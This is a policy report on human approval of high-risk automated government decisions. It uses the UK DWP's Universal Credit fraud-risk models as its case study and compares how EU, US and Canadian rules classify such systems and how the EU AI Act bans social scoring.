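# Human approval of high-risk automated decisions in government

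## What an automated government decision is, and where a person can enter it

An automated decision system is software that makes an official decision about a person or business, or produces a score, ranking or recommendation used to make one. Governments use these systems in welfare, immigration, taxation, criminal justice and child protection. A decision is consequential if it has legal or similarly serious effects on someone, such as refusal of a benefit or detention. Some laws class the use of automated systems for consequential decisions as high-risk, and lawmakers often require human approval for such uses, meaning that a named official must accept, change or reject the system's output before the decision takes effect. Human review is a broader term that covers any re-examination of a decision by a person, including after it takes effect.

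How much an official's approval can affect a decision depends on when the official enters the process and what the software has already decided. A benefit claim illustrates this well because it passes through many steps.

### One claim, from data to appeal

A woman might work part-time in a shop and receive Universal Credit, the UK's main benefit for working-age people on low incomes. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays the benefit, wants to know whether she is getting the right amount.

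The process starts with data matching, the comparison of records from two or more sources. Software can do this for millions of people at once. In 2026 DWP issued its first notice requiring banks to help. Under this scheme, as the Department for Work and Pensions' *Government unleashes £1.2 billion crackdown as part of anti-fraud drive* explains, banks check accounts that receive benefits against certain eligibility rules, and flag those whose holders may have undeclared savings or may have stayed abroad too long. The department adds that a flag does not indicate wrongdoing. People write the matching rules, and people have to sort out the bad matches. These are a practical problem: auditors who visited a DWP service centre for the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) saw that staff could enter an address in several formats, which made it harder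 to match one claimant's records with each other. (The National Audit Office is the UK's public spending watchdog.)

A machine learning model, which is software that derives its rules from past cases instead of following rules that a person wrote, then estimates the probability that the claim contains fraud or error. People choose the past cases and decide what counts as an error in them, and this second decision is open to dispute. In the National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026), the auditors repeat a complaint they have made since 2018-19: when a claimant misreports income from another benefit, DWP sometimes classes this as the claimant's error even though its own records show what the other benefit pays. A model trained on cases labelled this way reproduces the department's disputed view of what counts as a claimant's error.

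At the selection stage, software sends claims that score above a threshold to a person for review. It can also select claims by simple rules or at random. People can add cases too, since DWP takes referrals from its staff and the public. A person can also remove a case or put it on hold, for instance if the claimant is in hospital.

In some systems the software then recommends paying the claim, refusing it, or reducing the award by a given amount. In DWP's reviews of existing claims, a human agent does the equivalent work, reading the evidence and interviewing the claimant. Many of these agents work for a contractor, TP, and have no authority to decide entitlement, so they pass any claim that needs such a decision to DWP staff.

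A person or software then makes the decision. Software can write the whole notice that follows, although a person may have to explain it to a claimant who does not understand it. People do more of the work on appeal. The claimant can ask the department to reconsider and can then go to an independent tribunal, where software does little beyond producing the record. An appeal may restore her money after a delay, but it cannot undo the weeks she spent under review.

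### Four arrangements

The decision step itself can take several forms, and official statements about "keeping a human involved" often leave it unclear which one they mean.

A system can make some decisions without a person, as in DWP's handling of Universal Credit advances, which are loans to claimants who cannot wait for their first payment. Since May 2022 a machine learning model has scored requests for advances. When a score passes the threshold, DWP pauses the payment until a caseworker has looked at the request. The National Audit Office notes, in a comparison of payment times, that other requests go through automatically. It also states that caseworkers always make the final decision about whether a claim is legitimate, but this seems to hold only for the requests that reach them. In effect, the system can approve a request by itself, but only a person can refuse one. This is sensible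 from the claimant's point of view, because a wrongful refusal can leave a household with no money, while a wrongful approval costs the government some money.

In another arrangement, the system recommends a decision and an official approves it, which is human approval in the strict sense. If the official's decision departs from the recommendation, it is an override. Officials can err by following an automated recommendation when other available information shows it to be wrong, which is called automation bias, or by rejecting correct automated advice because it comes from a machine, which is called algorithm aversion. This report later discusses experiments on how often officials show automation bias.

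An official can also decide with a risk score in view. The software provides no recommended answer, so the official has to reach a conclusion from the score and the rest of the file. This differs only slightly from a recommendation, because a score of 95 out of 100 on a fraud scale leaves little doubt about which answer it supports. DWP has tried to avoid this problem in its advances process by removing the score before the file reaches the caseworker. It also mixes the high-risk referrals with a control group, so that caseworkers do not know whether the model generated a given referral. However, a caseworker who cannot see the score cannot question it.

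Finally, a person might review a decision only after someone appeals it. Until then, the process is fully automated. The review protects people who notice a mistake, know they can contest it and have the energy to do so.

All of these describe who makes the decision, but not who or what chose the case. An official can decide every case carefully while software determines which people have to go through the process, and DWP's newest model works at that earlier stage.

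### The Universal Credit review model

A Targeted Case Review checks whether a claimant is getting the correct amount of Universal Credit. *Targeted Case Review*, a guide from the Welfare Benefits Unit, which trains benefits advisers, explains that a case at risk of being incorrect may involve overpayment, underpayment or fraud. The agent reviews the claim, not a decision made by software. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) set up the programme in 2022. According to its board paper *TCR Update* (2022), agents first practised on randomly selected cases and then moved to cases picked out by the department's risk rules. They had completed about 1.15 million reviews by March 2025, and Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson, in *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration* (2026), expect the scheme to reach millions of claimants in the coming years. Agents averaged only 1.07 reviews a day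 in 2024-25, so the choice of which claims to review matters a great deal to DWP.

In November 2026 the press reported that the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) was testing a machine learning model to help select Universal Credit cases for review. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* gives the department's account. Dame Sarah Healey, DWP's permanent secretary and most senior civil servant, said that the model helps officials prioritise cases, that existing safeguards and equality standards apply to the trial, and that the department would consider alternatives if the model did not perform as expected. A spokesperson said that decisions on the selected cases would "always be made by a DWP member of staff".

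DWP had given Parliament a narrower statement a few weeks earlier. Ben Spencer, a Conservative MP, asked how many claims AI or machine learning models had referred for investigation in each year since 2023, what proportion of those referrals staff had upheld, and how the rates differed by legally protected characteristics such as age, sex and disability. The reply of 22 October, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), gave none of these numbers, but said that the department does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation".

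The two statements are compatible only because of the word "directly". A case review is separate from a fraud investigation but can lead to one, because an agent who suspects fraud passes the claim to DWP's counter-fraud team. If a model picks the claim and an agent then passes it on, the model has not referred anyone directly. The model for advances seems to fall outside the answer for the same reason, because it sends requests to caseworkers, not investigators. So the answer is not evidence that machine learning plays no part in who is investigated. Neither statement gives a figure for the new model's accuracy.

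### What selection costs the person selected

DWP's assurance that staff make the decisions applies to the end of the process, but claimants bear a good part of the burden before then. When an agent opens a review, the claimant receives a message in her online account giving her two weeks to supply evidence. If she misses the deadline, DWP may suspend her payments. She then has a telephone interview about her circumstances. She can therefore lose income before anyone has found a mistake in her claim.

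*Risky business*, an article by Stevens for the charity Child Poverty Action Group (CPAG), describes claimants whose benefit DWP suspended for months after earlier checks flagged them as a high fraud risk. One MP told the House of Commons that 29 of her constituents had contacted her about suspended payments. If a review finds an overpayment, DWP recovers the money and, according to CPAG's *DWP's Targeted Case Review*, may also prosecute or seek a penalty.

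The Department for Work and Pensions' *DWP blocks £1 billion in incorrect payments* argues that overpayments can push claimants into debt. That is true, and reviews also uncover people who are getting too little. Someone whose claim is wrong may well be better off if DWP finds out early, but a claimant whose claim was right has to do the work of proving it and gains nothing from the review.

Selection can also spread that work unevenly. DWP tested its advances model for this by comparing, for each group, how often the model rated requests as high risk with how often caseworkers then confirmed fraud in those requests. In 2024-25 the model over-referred claimants aged 45 and above and people who were not UK nationals. Caseworkers eventually approve legitimate requests, and the median delay was one day, but people in these groups still had to find extra documents more often than their rate of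 fraud warranted. The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group at York Law School, has said that earlier DWP tools also disproportionately flagged disabled claimants. The 2024-25 assessment can neither confirm nor refute this, because too few claimants had answered the department's equality questionnaire and age was the only one of the nine protected characteristics DWP could analyse.

### What the 21 per cent figure means

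Press coverage of the trial reported that only 21 per cent of reviews identify payment errors, a figure IBTimes UK credits to the Administrative Fairness Lab. Statistics already published by the department confirm it. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025) reports 1,149,940 completed reviews up to March 2025, of which 243,600, or 21 per cent, found something incorrect. The yearly rate fell as the programme grew, from 32 per cent in 2022-23 to 24 and then 20 per cent.

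In the other 906,340 reviews the agent found nothing wrong. A claim that a system flags as suspect and that turns out to be correct is a false positive. An incorrect claim that the system fails to flag is a false negative. The share of flagged cases that really are incorrect, which statisticians call precision and DWP calls the hit rate, is

precision = true positives ÷ (true positives + false positives).

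When most people's claims are correct, even fairly good software can be expected to have low precision. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 500 of 10,000 claims are incorrect. A model catches 400 of them and wrongly flags 950 of the 9,500 correct claims. It has classified almost 90 per cent of all claims correctly, but 950 of the 1,350 people it flagged, or 70 per cent, have nothing wrong with their claims. A higher threshold would normally spare some of these people but let more incorrect claims through. Officials have to choose the threshold because the choice depends on which mistake is worse, and the model cannot judge that.

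The 21 per cent includes underpayments as well as overpayments, and an overpayment may come from an honest mistake by the claimant or the department, so it is not a fraud rate. It is a share of claims, whereas the 8.5 per cent that DWP overpaid on Universal Credit in 2025-26 is a share of spending. Some of the 906,340 are not strictly false positives, because DWP picks some cases at random to look for new types of error, and nobody had predicted that those claims would be wrong.

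The 21 per cent figure describes reviews that DWP selected by simple rules or at random, so it does not measure the new model's performance. As late as October 2025, the National Audit Office counted only one machine learning model in live use, the one for advances. The figure is better read as the baseline that the new model has to improve on.

Even the baseline figures leave it unclear whether targeting finds incorrect claims more often than random selection would. In 2024-25, targeted reviews had a hit rate of 20 per cent, while DWP's random sample for its annual fraud and error statistics found 24 per cent of cases incorrect. DWP replies that the sample counts any discrepancy of 10p or more, while the reviews go after larger sums. In its own equality analysis, DWP credits targeting with finding more error, by around 12 percentage points. A fair test of the new model would have agents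 review the claims it selects and a random draw of claims in the same way, without knowing which were which, and then compare the hit rates for each group of claimants. DWP already mixes control cases into its advances process, so it knows how to run such a test.

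## Which government decisions count as high-risk

Public bodies in the European Union, the US federal government and Canada must determine which legal category an automated decision system falls into, because the category determines their duties to test the system, document it and keep a person in charge. EU law lists the high-risk uses, US federal agencies judge how far a decision rests on the software's output, and Canadian federal departments score the system using a questionnaire. None of these rules governs DWP, but its models are useful test cases for them.

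### The EU's list

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, classifies systems as high-risk in two ways. The first applies to safety components of regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices. The second is a list of uses in an annex, and it covers government decisions about people. Public bodies may use high-risk systems that meet the Act's requirements, but the Act bans certain other practices outright, including some forms of social scoring.

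The EU AI Act's *Annex III* has eight headings. These are the entries that matter most to public bodies:

| Area | Uses on the list |
|---|---|
| Benefits and public services | Judging whether a person is eligible for essential assistance, including healthcare; granting, reducing, revoking or reclaiming it |
| Emergency calls | Classifying calls; dispatching police, fire or medical crews, or setting their order; triage of emergency patients |
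| Policing | Estimating the risk that someone will become a victim of crime, or will offend or re-offend; lie detection; judging the reliability of evidence; profiling people during an investigation |
| Migration, asylum and borders | Lie detection; estimating the security, health or irregular-migration risk a person poses; helping to examine asylum, visa and residence applications; identifying people, except by checking travel documents |
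| Justice | Helping a court to research facts and law and to apply the law to a case |
| Education | Admitting students or assigning them to institutions; evaluating what they have learned; assessing which level of education suits them; watching for cheating in tests |

The entries on policing and migration in Annex III apply only as far as other law permits the use, so listing lie detectors there does not make them lawful. Which entry applies can also depend on who uses the tool. A score for the risk of re-offending comes under policing when the police use it. If a judge consults the same score before a bail hearing, the entry on justice seems to fit better, but it covers the score only if the score helps the court apply the law to the facts.

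The list is also closed, so a use missing from it is not high-risk by this route, however much it affects someone, until the EU amends the annex. Child protection is hard to classify because Annex III does not name it. The entry on possible victims of crime covers only law enforcement bodies and those acting for them, and the entry on benefits concerns help that people apply for or receive. A child-welfare agency that scores referrals might still come under one of these entries, but someone would have to make that argument.

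The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explains the entries. The guidelines are not binding, and the companion chapter, *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), notes that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The drafts are still the best available guide to how regulators are likely to read the Act.

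The Commission reads the list broadly for benefits. It counts unemployment, sickness, housing and family benefits as essential assistance, along with old-age pensions and social housing, but not tax relief. It treats a system as high-risk even if the system only assesses eligibility and plays no part in the award. In one of its examples, which is close to DWP's model for Universal Credit advances, software flags applications for sickness benefit that show signs of fraud, and a case handler then decides whether the claim is fraudulent. The Commission classes this as high-risk because the flag determines who faces further scrutiny, delay or suspension. On that reasoning, having staff make the final decision, as DWP says they do, would not keep its model out of the category.

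The entry does not cover software that only routes applications to an office or official, since it does not evaluate the applicant. It also does not cover software that assesses claims from companies.

Whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, which the provider defines. (A provider is the company or public body that develops the system or has it developed.) The Commission has tried to close some loopholes. If several modules together materially influence a decision about someone, it counts them as one system, even if one of them would have been exempt on its own. A private contractor that does a public authority's work is treated the same way as the authority. According to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a note for businesses, a provider that markets its product for high-risk uses can't avoid the classification by putting a disclaimer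 in the terms of use.

### The four exemptions, and the profiling rule

Under Article 6(3) of the Act, the provider may exempt a system with a listed use from the high-risk label if the system meets any one of four conditions. Under all four, the system should not materially influence the outcome of a decision.

- The system performs a narrow procedural task. Software that sorts school applications by the grade applied for would qualify, as would software that finds duplicate attachments in a visa file. Software that scores or ranks the material, or labels documents as more or less useful, would probably not.
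- The system improves the result of a human activity that someone has already completed. It might flag contradictions in a finished decision, or link each conclusion to the evidence for it. It may not replace the decision with a substantially different one or alter anyone's legal or economic position.
- The system detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them. A benefits agency could use it to find completed eligibility checks that differ from earlier ones in similar cases. Someone may then change the original assessment, but only after a proper human review that goes back to the evidence.
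- The system performs a preparatory task. It can give a case handler the relevant legal provisions and internal guidance, for example. Once it evaluates the particular case or recommends an outcome, it is doing more than preparing.

The provider makes this assessment itself, documents it and registers the system. Meeting one condition is enough even if some risk remains, so the provider does not have to show separately that the system is harmless. This gives providers considerable discretion. In response, the Commission says the conditions must be read narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights.

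A system that profiles people for a listed use is always high-risk, because none of the exemptions applies to it. The Act takes its definition of profiling from EU data protection law, where it means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their economic situation, health, reliability or likely behaviour.

The rule is probably this strict because the exemptions are meant for software that does not affect the substance of a decision. Profiling produces a judgement about the person, and an official who reads that judgement already has part of an answer. A prediction that a claimant is likely to commit fraud, for example, is hard to describe as filing or preparation.

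Sorting people by age, sex or height is not necessarily profiling if nobody draws a conclusion about them from it. Customs software that scores a consignment by its route, contents and container number is not profiling either, because it assesses goods rather than a person. However, the rule can also apply to systems that profile someone other than the applicant. The Commission describes a tool that looks for unusual recruitment decisions and, in doing so, evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. The tool might otherwise have qualified for the exemption under the condition on decision patterns, but it loses the exemption because it profiles the recruiters.

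In practice, most fraud scores that benefit agencies assign to individual claimants cannot qualify for an exemption from the high-risk category. The exemptions are more useful for clerical software that supports the decision, such as translation, document conversion and search tools.

### When the EU rules take effect

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 and moved the date for Annex III uses to 2 December 2027. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) attributes the delay partly to missing technical standards. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one of the standards for high-risk systems. Member states had also been slow to set up their national authorities.

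A system already on the market or in service before 2 December 2027 is subject to the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A welfare agency that introduces a scoring tool in November 2027 and does not redesign it could therefore run it for more than two and a half years before the requirements apply.

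The guidelines are also late. They were due on 2 February 2026, according to *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The European Commission published the draft on 19 May, and the consultation closed in July. The Commission had not adopted a final version by 20 November 2026, when The Legal 500 published its note. *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a blog post by the software vendor Secure Privacy, reports that the Commission intends to adopt one by the end of the year. Until then, public bodies are classifying their systems using a draft that could still change.

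### The American "principal basis" test

US federal agencies take their rules on AI from memorandum M-25-21, which the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises them, issued in April 2025. The memorandum, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), defines high-impact AI as AI whose output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on certain interests. These include civil rights and privacy, health and safety, and access to housing, credit, jobs and government services.

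An agency therefore has to consider both how serious the decision is and how much it depends on the software. In the EU, the second question comes up only when a provider claims an exemption. The output can be *a* principal basis for a decision without being the only one, but Vought does not explain how large its part has to be, which leaves agencies a lot of discretion.

To limit that discretion, the memorandum lists 15 categories of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact. The benefits category covers applications for critical federal services and benefits, checks on continuing eligibility, fraud detection and penalties. Others cover risk assessments of individuals by law enforcement, decisions about bail, sentencing and parole, and risk assessments of foreign nationals who want to enter the country. An agency can still decide that a particular use does not meet the definition,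 but an official must then notify the agency's chief AI officer in writing, and the agency must generally publish a summary with its reasons.

The presumption is weaker than it looks because it applies to AI "that serves as a principal basis" for a decision, and whether the AI does so is half of what an agency would expect the presumption to settle. An agency that thinks its software only informs officials can argue that it has rebutted the presumption or that the presumption never applied.

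The memorandum also excludes software that follows only rules written by people. It would therefore not cover the simple risk rules that DWP has used to pick claims for review, although losing two weeks to a review probably matters as much to a claimant whichever kind of software selected her. Small, short pilots are exempt from the main safeguards if the chief AI officer certifies them, but the agency must still apply those safeguards where practicable.

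If a use is high-impact, the agency has to test the system before deployment, write an impact assessment, monitor the results, train the operators, and provide for human oversight and appeals. An agency that does not do these things has to stop using the AI, unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. The agency itself decides whether a use is high-impact, and therefore whether it has to meet these requirements.

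### Canada's points system

Canada includes nearly all automated decision systems and then grades them. The federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers systems that make or support administrative decisions, meaning those that can affect a person's legal rights, privileges or interests. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that the technology can be anything from simple rules to machine learning, provided it replaces or assists human judgement. The directive covers data matching if the results go to an officer, and summaries of client files that an officer will use to decide eligibility, but not checks that an applicant has filled in every mandatory field. It covers pilots once their outputs affect real clients. It applies to about 97 federal institutions, but not to the Canada Revenue Agency.

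How strict the rules are then depends on a questionnaire, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. (The secretariat supports the cabinet committee that oversees how the government is run.) Its 65 risk questions can add up to a raw impact score of 169 points. The largest shares are for data, with 55 points, and for impact, with 52, which includes effects on rights, health and income and how easily the department could reverse the decision. Another 41 questions measure what the department is doing to manage the risks, such as consulting people or keeping audit trails, and give a mitigation score of up to 77. The two combine as follows:

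- if the mitigation score is below 80 per cent of 77, current score = raw impact score;
- if the mitigation score is 80 per cent of 77 or more, current score = 0.85 × raw impact score.

The department expresses the current score as a percentage of 169. Level I (little to no impact) covers scores up to 25 per cent, Level II (moderate) from 26 to 50, Level III (high) from 51 to 75, and Level IV (very high) from 76 to 100.

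Suppose, with invented scores, that a department has a tool that ranks applications for unemployment support. The risk questions give it 92 points and the mitigation questions 65. Since 65 is 84 per cent of 77, the department takes 15 per cent off the raw score:

0.85 × 92 = 78.2, and 78.2 ÷ 169 = 46 per cent.

This puts the tool in Level II. A mitigation score of 61 instead of 65 would have been 79 per cent of the maximum, too low for a deduction. The current score would then have stayed at 92, or 54 per cent, which is Level III. Raising the mitigation score from 20 to 60 would not have changed the level, because both scores are too low for a deduction. The deduction can lower a system by one level at most.

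A points system makes departments consider matters that a list of uses would miss, such as whether a decision can be undone. But it is less precise than it looks, because someone had to choose the weights. A more basic weakness is that the instructions tell departments to select the lowest-scoring option when they do not know the answer to a question. A department that knows little about its own system can therefore get a lower level than one that has investigated its system. Departments have to publish their results, so outsiders can at least look for this problem.

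### Does adding a person lower the category?

Under the European Commission's draft, a public body cannot get lighter rules by having an official approve the software's output. The classification depends on what the system is for, which the official's approval does not change. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so it would be odd if providing that oversight removed a system from the category.

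The Commission does accept in the draft that the type and degree of human involvement can help a provider show that a task is only procedural or preparatory. For example, it exempts software that summarises medical reports for a healthcare benefit, partly because the case handler reviews the relevant information before deciding. It also exempts software that summarises an interview with a claimant, partly because the case handler was present and can check the summary. The software's own task is small in both examples. But a chatbot that answers legal questions about a particular claimant's case is high-risk in the draft, even though the case handler remains responsible for the decision.

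In the United States, Vought writes that a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight. Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's human resources agency, has since given agencies an interpretation of the test that puts more weight on the official's role. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, Kupor (2026) argues that an output is generally not a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the reasoning and adopts the result. His memorandum covers only hiring. OPM consulted OMB on it, but OMB has not adopted its assessments as official determinations, and M-25-21 prevails if the two conflict.

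Kupor writes that human oversight alone does not exempt a use of software from the high-impact category. A use is exempt when the official's own review supplies the justification for the decision. If officials in practice just sign off on the software's output, he would have the agency treat the use as high-impact, whatever the written procedure. An official who rejects an applicant and merely restates the software's reasons has not done an independent review.

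Kupor and the European Commission agree about rubber-stamping and nearly agree about software that only summarises documents. They disagree about tools that rank people when an official checks the work properly. Kupor thinks that even scoring and ranking job candidates is typically not high-impact if the official can trace each score to the agency's scoring plan and the candidate's own answers, and would reach the same result from the source documents. In the EU, the same tool would be high-risk however careful the official was, because Annex III of the AI Act lists software that filters job applications and evaluates candidates.

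The disagreement is about what "high-risk" means. If it means that a mistake would do serious harm, a decision stays high-risk even when a diligent official reviews it, because the review makes a mistake less likely but not less harmful. If it means that software has real power over the outcome, a decision that an official truly makes is not high-risk. Both definitions are coherent, and M-25-21 contains some of each.

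Kupor's reading is harder to apply, however, because it makes the category depend on how officials behave, and an agency has to classify a system before deployment, when it only has a plan for their behavior. Under his model paperwork, the agency reconsiders if audits show that the review is not working as described, but the memorandum does not require an agency to monitor a use it has classified as not high-impact. Some duties remain, such as keeping each hiring action auditable and periodically checking that the software applies veterans' preference correctly, but the memorandum no longer requires testing, an impact assessment or an independent review of that assessment. This is a lot to give up in return for an official's diligence, especially since an official who rereads every document saves little time by using the software.

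Canada avoids most of the problem because its directive applies to partial automation, including cases in which an officer makes the final decision. Adding an officer therefore cannot take a system out of scope, though it might once have affected the system's score. An older version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's questionnaire, in use in May 2024, included full or partial automation among the matters its impact questions covered, but the current description does not mention it. Putting in place the safeguards the directive requires for a system's level, including the extent of human involvement, does not lower that level unless a new assessment does so.

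### One tool under three schemes

The differences are easier to see with a single tool. An agency might receive more applications for unemployment support than its staff can process, so it uses software to estimate whether each applicant qualifies and put the applications in order. Officials start at the top of the list and decide every case themselves.

This software is high-risk in the EU. The Commission's draft classifies almost exactly this example as high-risk because the order affects when people get their money and whether they can get it at all. The exemptions do not apply, because ranking is more than a procedural task, estimating whether someone qualifies is more than preparation, and the software very likely does profiling, since it evaluates people's economic situation from their personal data. Having officials at the end of the process does not change the classification.

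The answer is less certain in the United States, partly because M-25-21 binds only federal agencies and the states run unemployment insurance. If a federal agency did use the tool, the tool would fall within the benefits category that agencies presume to be high-impact. The agency might reply, borrowing Kupor's reasoning about hiring, that officials decide each application on its own record and that the ranking is not a principal basis for any award or refusal. That argument is reasonable for the awards, but it does not work for the order in which officials reach the applications, because the ranking alone determines that order. Whether the tool is high-impact then depends on whether a place in the queue is an "action" with a significant effect. It surely is for someone who has just lost a job and waits an extra two months for a first payment. The agency would have a better case if the ranking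 moved people by only a day or two.

Canada's directive covers the tool because the software works out its own criteria for triage. It would not cover triage by a rule in the legislation, such as age or province. The score determines the level, which with the invented figures above would be II or III, depending on how well the department had managed the risks.

A real assessment suggests that the level could be even lower. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* include a machine learning tool that apparently sorts work on Employment Insurance, the country's unemployment benefit, and helps give priority to active claims. It scored 30 points for risk and 29 for mitigation, which put it in Level I, where the directive required neither peer review nor notice to claimants. The assessment predates the current questionnaire. On the scale in use in May 2024, which had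 a maximum of 126 points, a score of 30 is just under 24 per cent, close to the top of Level I.

The Canadian tool seems to deal with recalculating existing claims, and officers do the recalculation if a claimant asks about her file, so a low place in the queue may do less harm than it would to a new applicant. Even so, both tools determine whose unemployment claim gets attention first. The Commission would classify the other tool as high-risk whatever officials did afterwards, while the Canadian department placed its own in the lowest of four levels.

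## How social scoring is defined, and how China's social credit system compares

The AI Act bans social scoring, so testing and supervision cannot make a social scoring system legal as they can a high-risk system. Social scoring means, roughly, evaluating people over time by their behaviour or characteristics and then treating them badly in an unrelated context or disproportionately. China does not give every citizen a score, though politicians and journalists often explain the ban by saying that it does. Most of what China does have would probably fall outside the EU's definition.

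### The ban, element by element

Article 5(1)(c) of the EU AI Act makes it illegal to market, put into service or use an AI system that meets all of these conditions:

- The system evaluates or classifies natural persons, meaning human beings and not companies, or groups of them.
- It does this over a certain period of time.
- It relies on their social behaviour, or on personal or personality characteristics that someone knows or that software infers or predicts.
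- The resulting social score leads to detrimental or unfavourable treatment.
- That treatment happens in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from, or it is unjustified or disproportionate to the behaviour.

The ban took effect on 2 February 2025, and the European Commission published guidelines on it two days later. The guidelines contain dozens of examples, but *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, states that they are not binding.

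The Commission reads most of the conditions broadly, so they exclude very little. A score can be a number, a ranking or a label. Social behaviour includes paying debts, volunteering and obeying traffic rules. Personal characteristics include income, address, health, family situation and type of car, so together with social behaviour they cover nearly everything a government knows about anyone. Under the condition about time, a one-off rating drawn from a single narrow situation falls outside the ban, but the Commission warns against reading the condition so strictly that agencies could get around the ban. In its view, an asylum authority would meet the condition if it used data gathered over a period by cameras and motion sensors in refugee camps to work out which migrants might abscond.

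The threshold for unfavourable treatment is also low. The person does not have to suffer any damage, and the Commission's examples include singling people out for extra inspections on suspicion of fraud. If EU law applied to DWP, the claimants it picks for review would count as receiving unfavourable treatment even if every review ended in their favour. Rewarding some people may also count, because it implies less favourable treatment of everyone else.

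An ordinary benefit-fraud model can therefore meet all the conditions except the last, and its legality depends on whether the treatment is out of context, unjustified or disproportionate.

### Out of context or out of proportion

The Commission gives the example of a welfare agency that estimates the probability of fraud by recipients of household allowances. The system is illegal if the estimate draws on a spouse's nationality, an internet connection, behaviour on social platforms or performance at work, because these have no apparent link to fraud. The agency may use lawfully collected data that is relevant to the benefit. A tax authority also may not use taxpayers' social habits to choose which returns to inspect.

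The Commission illustrates disproportionate treatment with a hypothetical municipality that scores how trustworthy its residents are. Residents lose points for returning library books late, putting rubbish out on the wrong day or doing too little volunteering, and those with low scores lose public benefits. In another example, a public agency scores families to find children at risk, and officials remove children whose parents have only missed a few doctor's appointments or received traffic fines.

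Some systems fail on both counts. One of the Commission's examples closely follows the Dutch childcare-benefits affair, in which the tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters. Another, which roughly matches the popular picture of China's social credit system, is a government that rates citizens on their social lives, shopping and bill payments and then restricts their access to services, loans, travel and jobs.

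The ban does not affect lawful evaluation for a specific purpose, as a recital (an explanatory passage) in the EU AI Act confirms. The Commission gives many examples of scoring that remains legal:

- A lender scores a customer on her income, expenses and debts.
- An insurer raises a driver's premium because a device in the car recorded him speeding, provided the increase is proportionate to the risk.
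- A company checks customers for fraud using their past transactions.
- An online shop gives faster refunds to customers who rarely return goods, while other customers keep the standard process.

It also excludes passengers' star ratings of drivers, which only aggregate people's opinions, unless an AI system combines them with other data to evaluate the driver.

These examples are easier to agree with than to turn into a rule, because "unrelated" is vague. The developer of a fraud model may find that people without internet access make more errors in their claims, and could argue that this makes the data related. The Commission apparently wants a connection that a person could explain, not just a correlation. But it applies this standard inconsistently. It lists chronic illness and addiction among the data with no apparent connection to whether an unemployed person should get employment support,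 although a caseworker might consider them very relevant. It also thinks that the ban may apply to an authority that watches refugees to predict who will abscond, but that it does not affect using data about refugees' behaviour in a camp to decide on resettlement or employment, provided the authority follows migration law.

The Commission is more willing to accept a scoring system if national law specifies which data are relevant and keeps the consequences proportionate. A parliament can therefore do much to keep its agencies' systems outside the ban, although the national law must comply with EU law.

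### Why a signature does not make a banned system lawful

According to the European Commission, human approval does not by itself take an agency's system outside the ban. The score has to be a cause of a person's bad treatment, but it does not have to be the only one. In the Commission's example, a public authority uses AI to assess how trustworthy people are and combines the result with an official's assessment of additional facts. The ban still applies if the AI-generated score plays a "sufficiently important role" in the final decision and the other conditions hold.

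Human approval does not fix what is wrong with social scoring. If a city refuses someone housing benefit because she returned her library books late, the late returns are irrelevant to her claim even if an official signs the refusal. The official might catch a mistake in the record of when she returned them, but the decision would be just as objectionable if the record were correct.

The ban covers marketing a system as well as using it, and the Commission applies it to systems that could cause the harmful treatment even if they have not yet done so. A software company can therefore break the law before any official has seen a case.

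"Sufficiently important" leaves some room for argument, like the American "principal basis" test for high-impact AI. If an official investigates a case independently and decides it on other facts, the score may matter so little that the ban no longer applies. The agency would then have to explain why it needs the score at all. If a regulator investigates, the provider and the agency using the system must each show that the practice is legitimate. The agency could not rely on the official's signature and leave the regulator to prove that the official had not thought about the case.

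Real human involvement can take a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which gives people the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions. But having an official involved does not by itself take an agency's scoring system outside the EU AI Act's ban on social scoring. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* discusses the two rules together.

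### Other definitions of social scoring

In November 2021, UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. The recommendation, which is not binding, provides that AI systems should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance. It does not define social scoring, so a government can endorse it and keep a scoring system under another name.

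The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, signed in June 2025 and in effect since 1 January 2026, defines social scoring using much of the EU's wording, including the tests of unrelated context and disproportionate treatment. It also covers evaluations that infringe a constitutional or other legal right, and unlike the EU's ban, it does not require the evaluation to extend over time. But the Texas ban applies only to government bodies, while the EU's also applies to companies. The Texas ban also requires an intent to calculate or assign a social score or a similar estimate of the person. A Texas agency could therefore argue that it set out to detect fraud and never meant to give anyone a social score. That defence would not work in the EU, where the effects of the score matter more than how the agency describes it.

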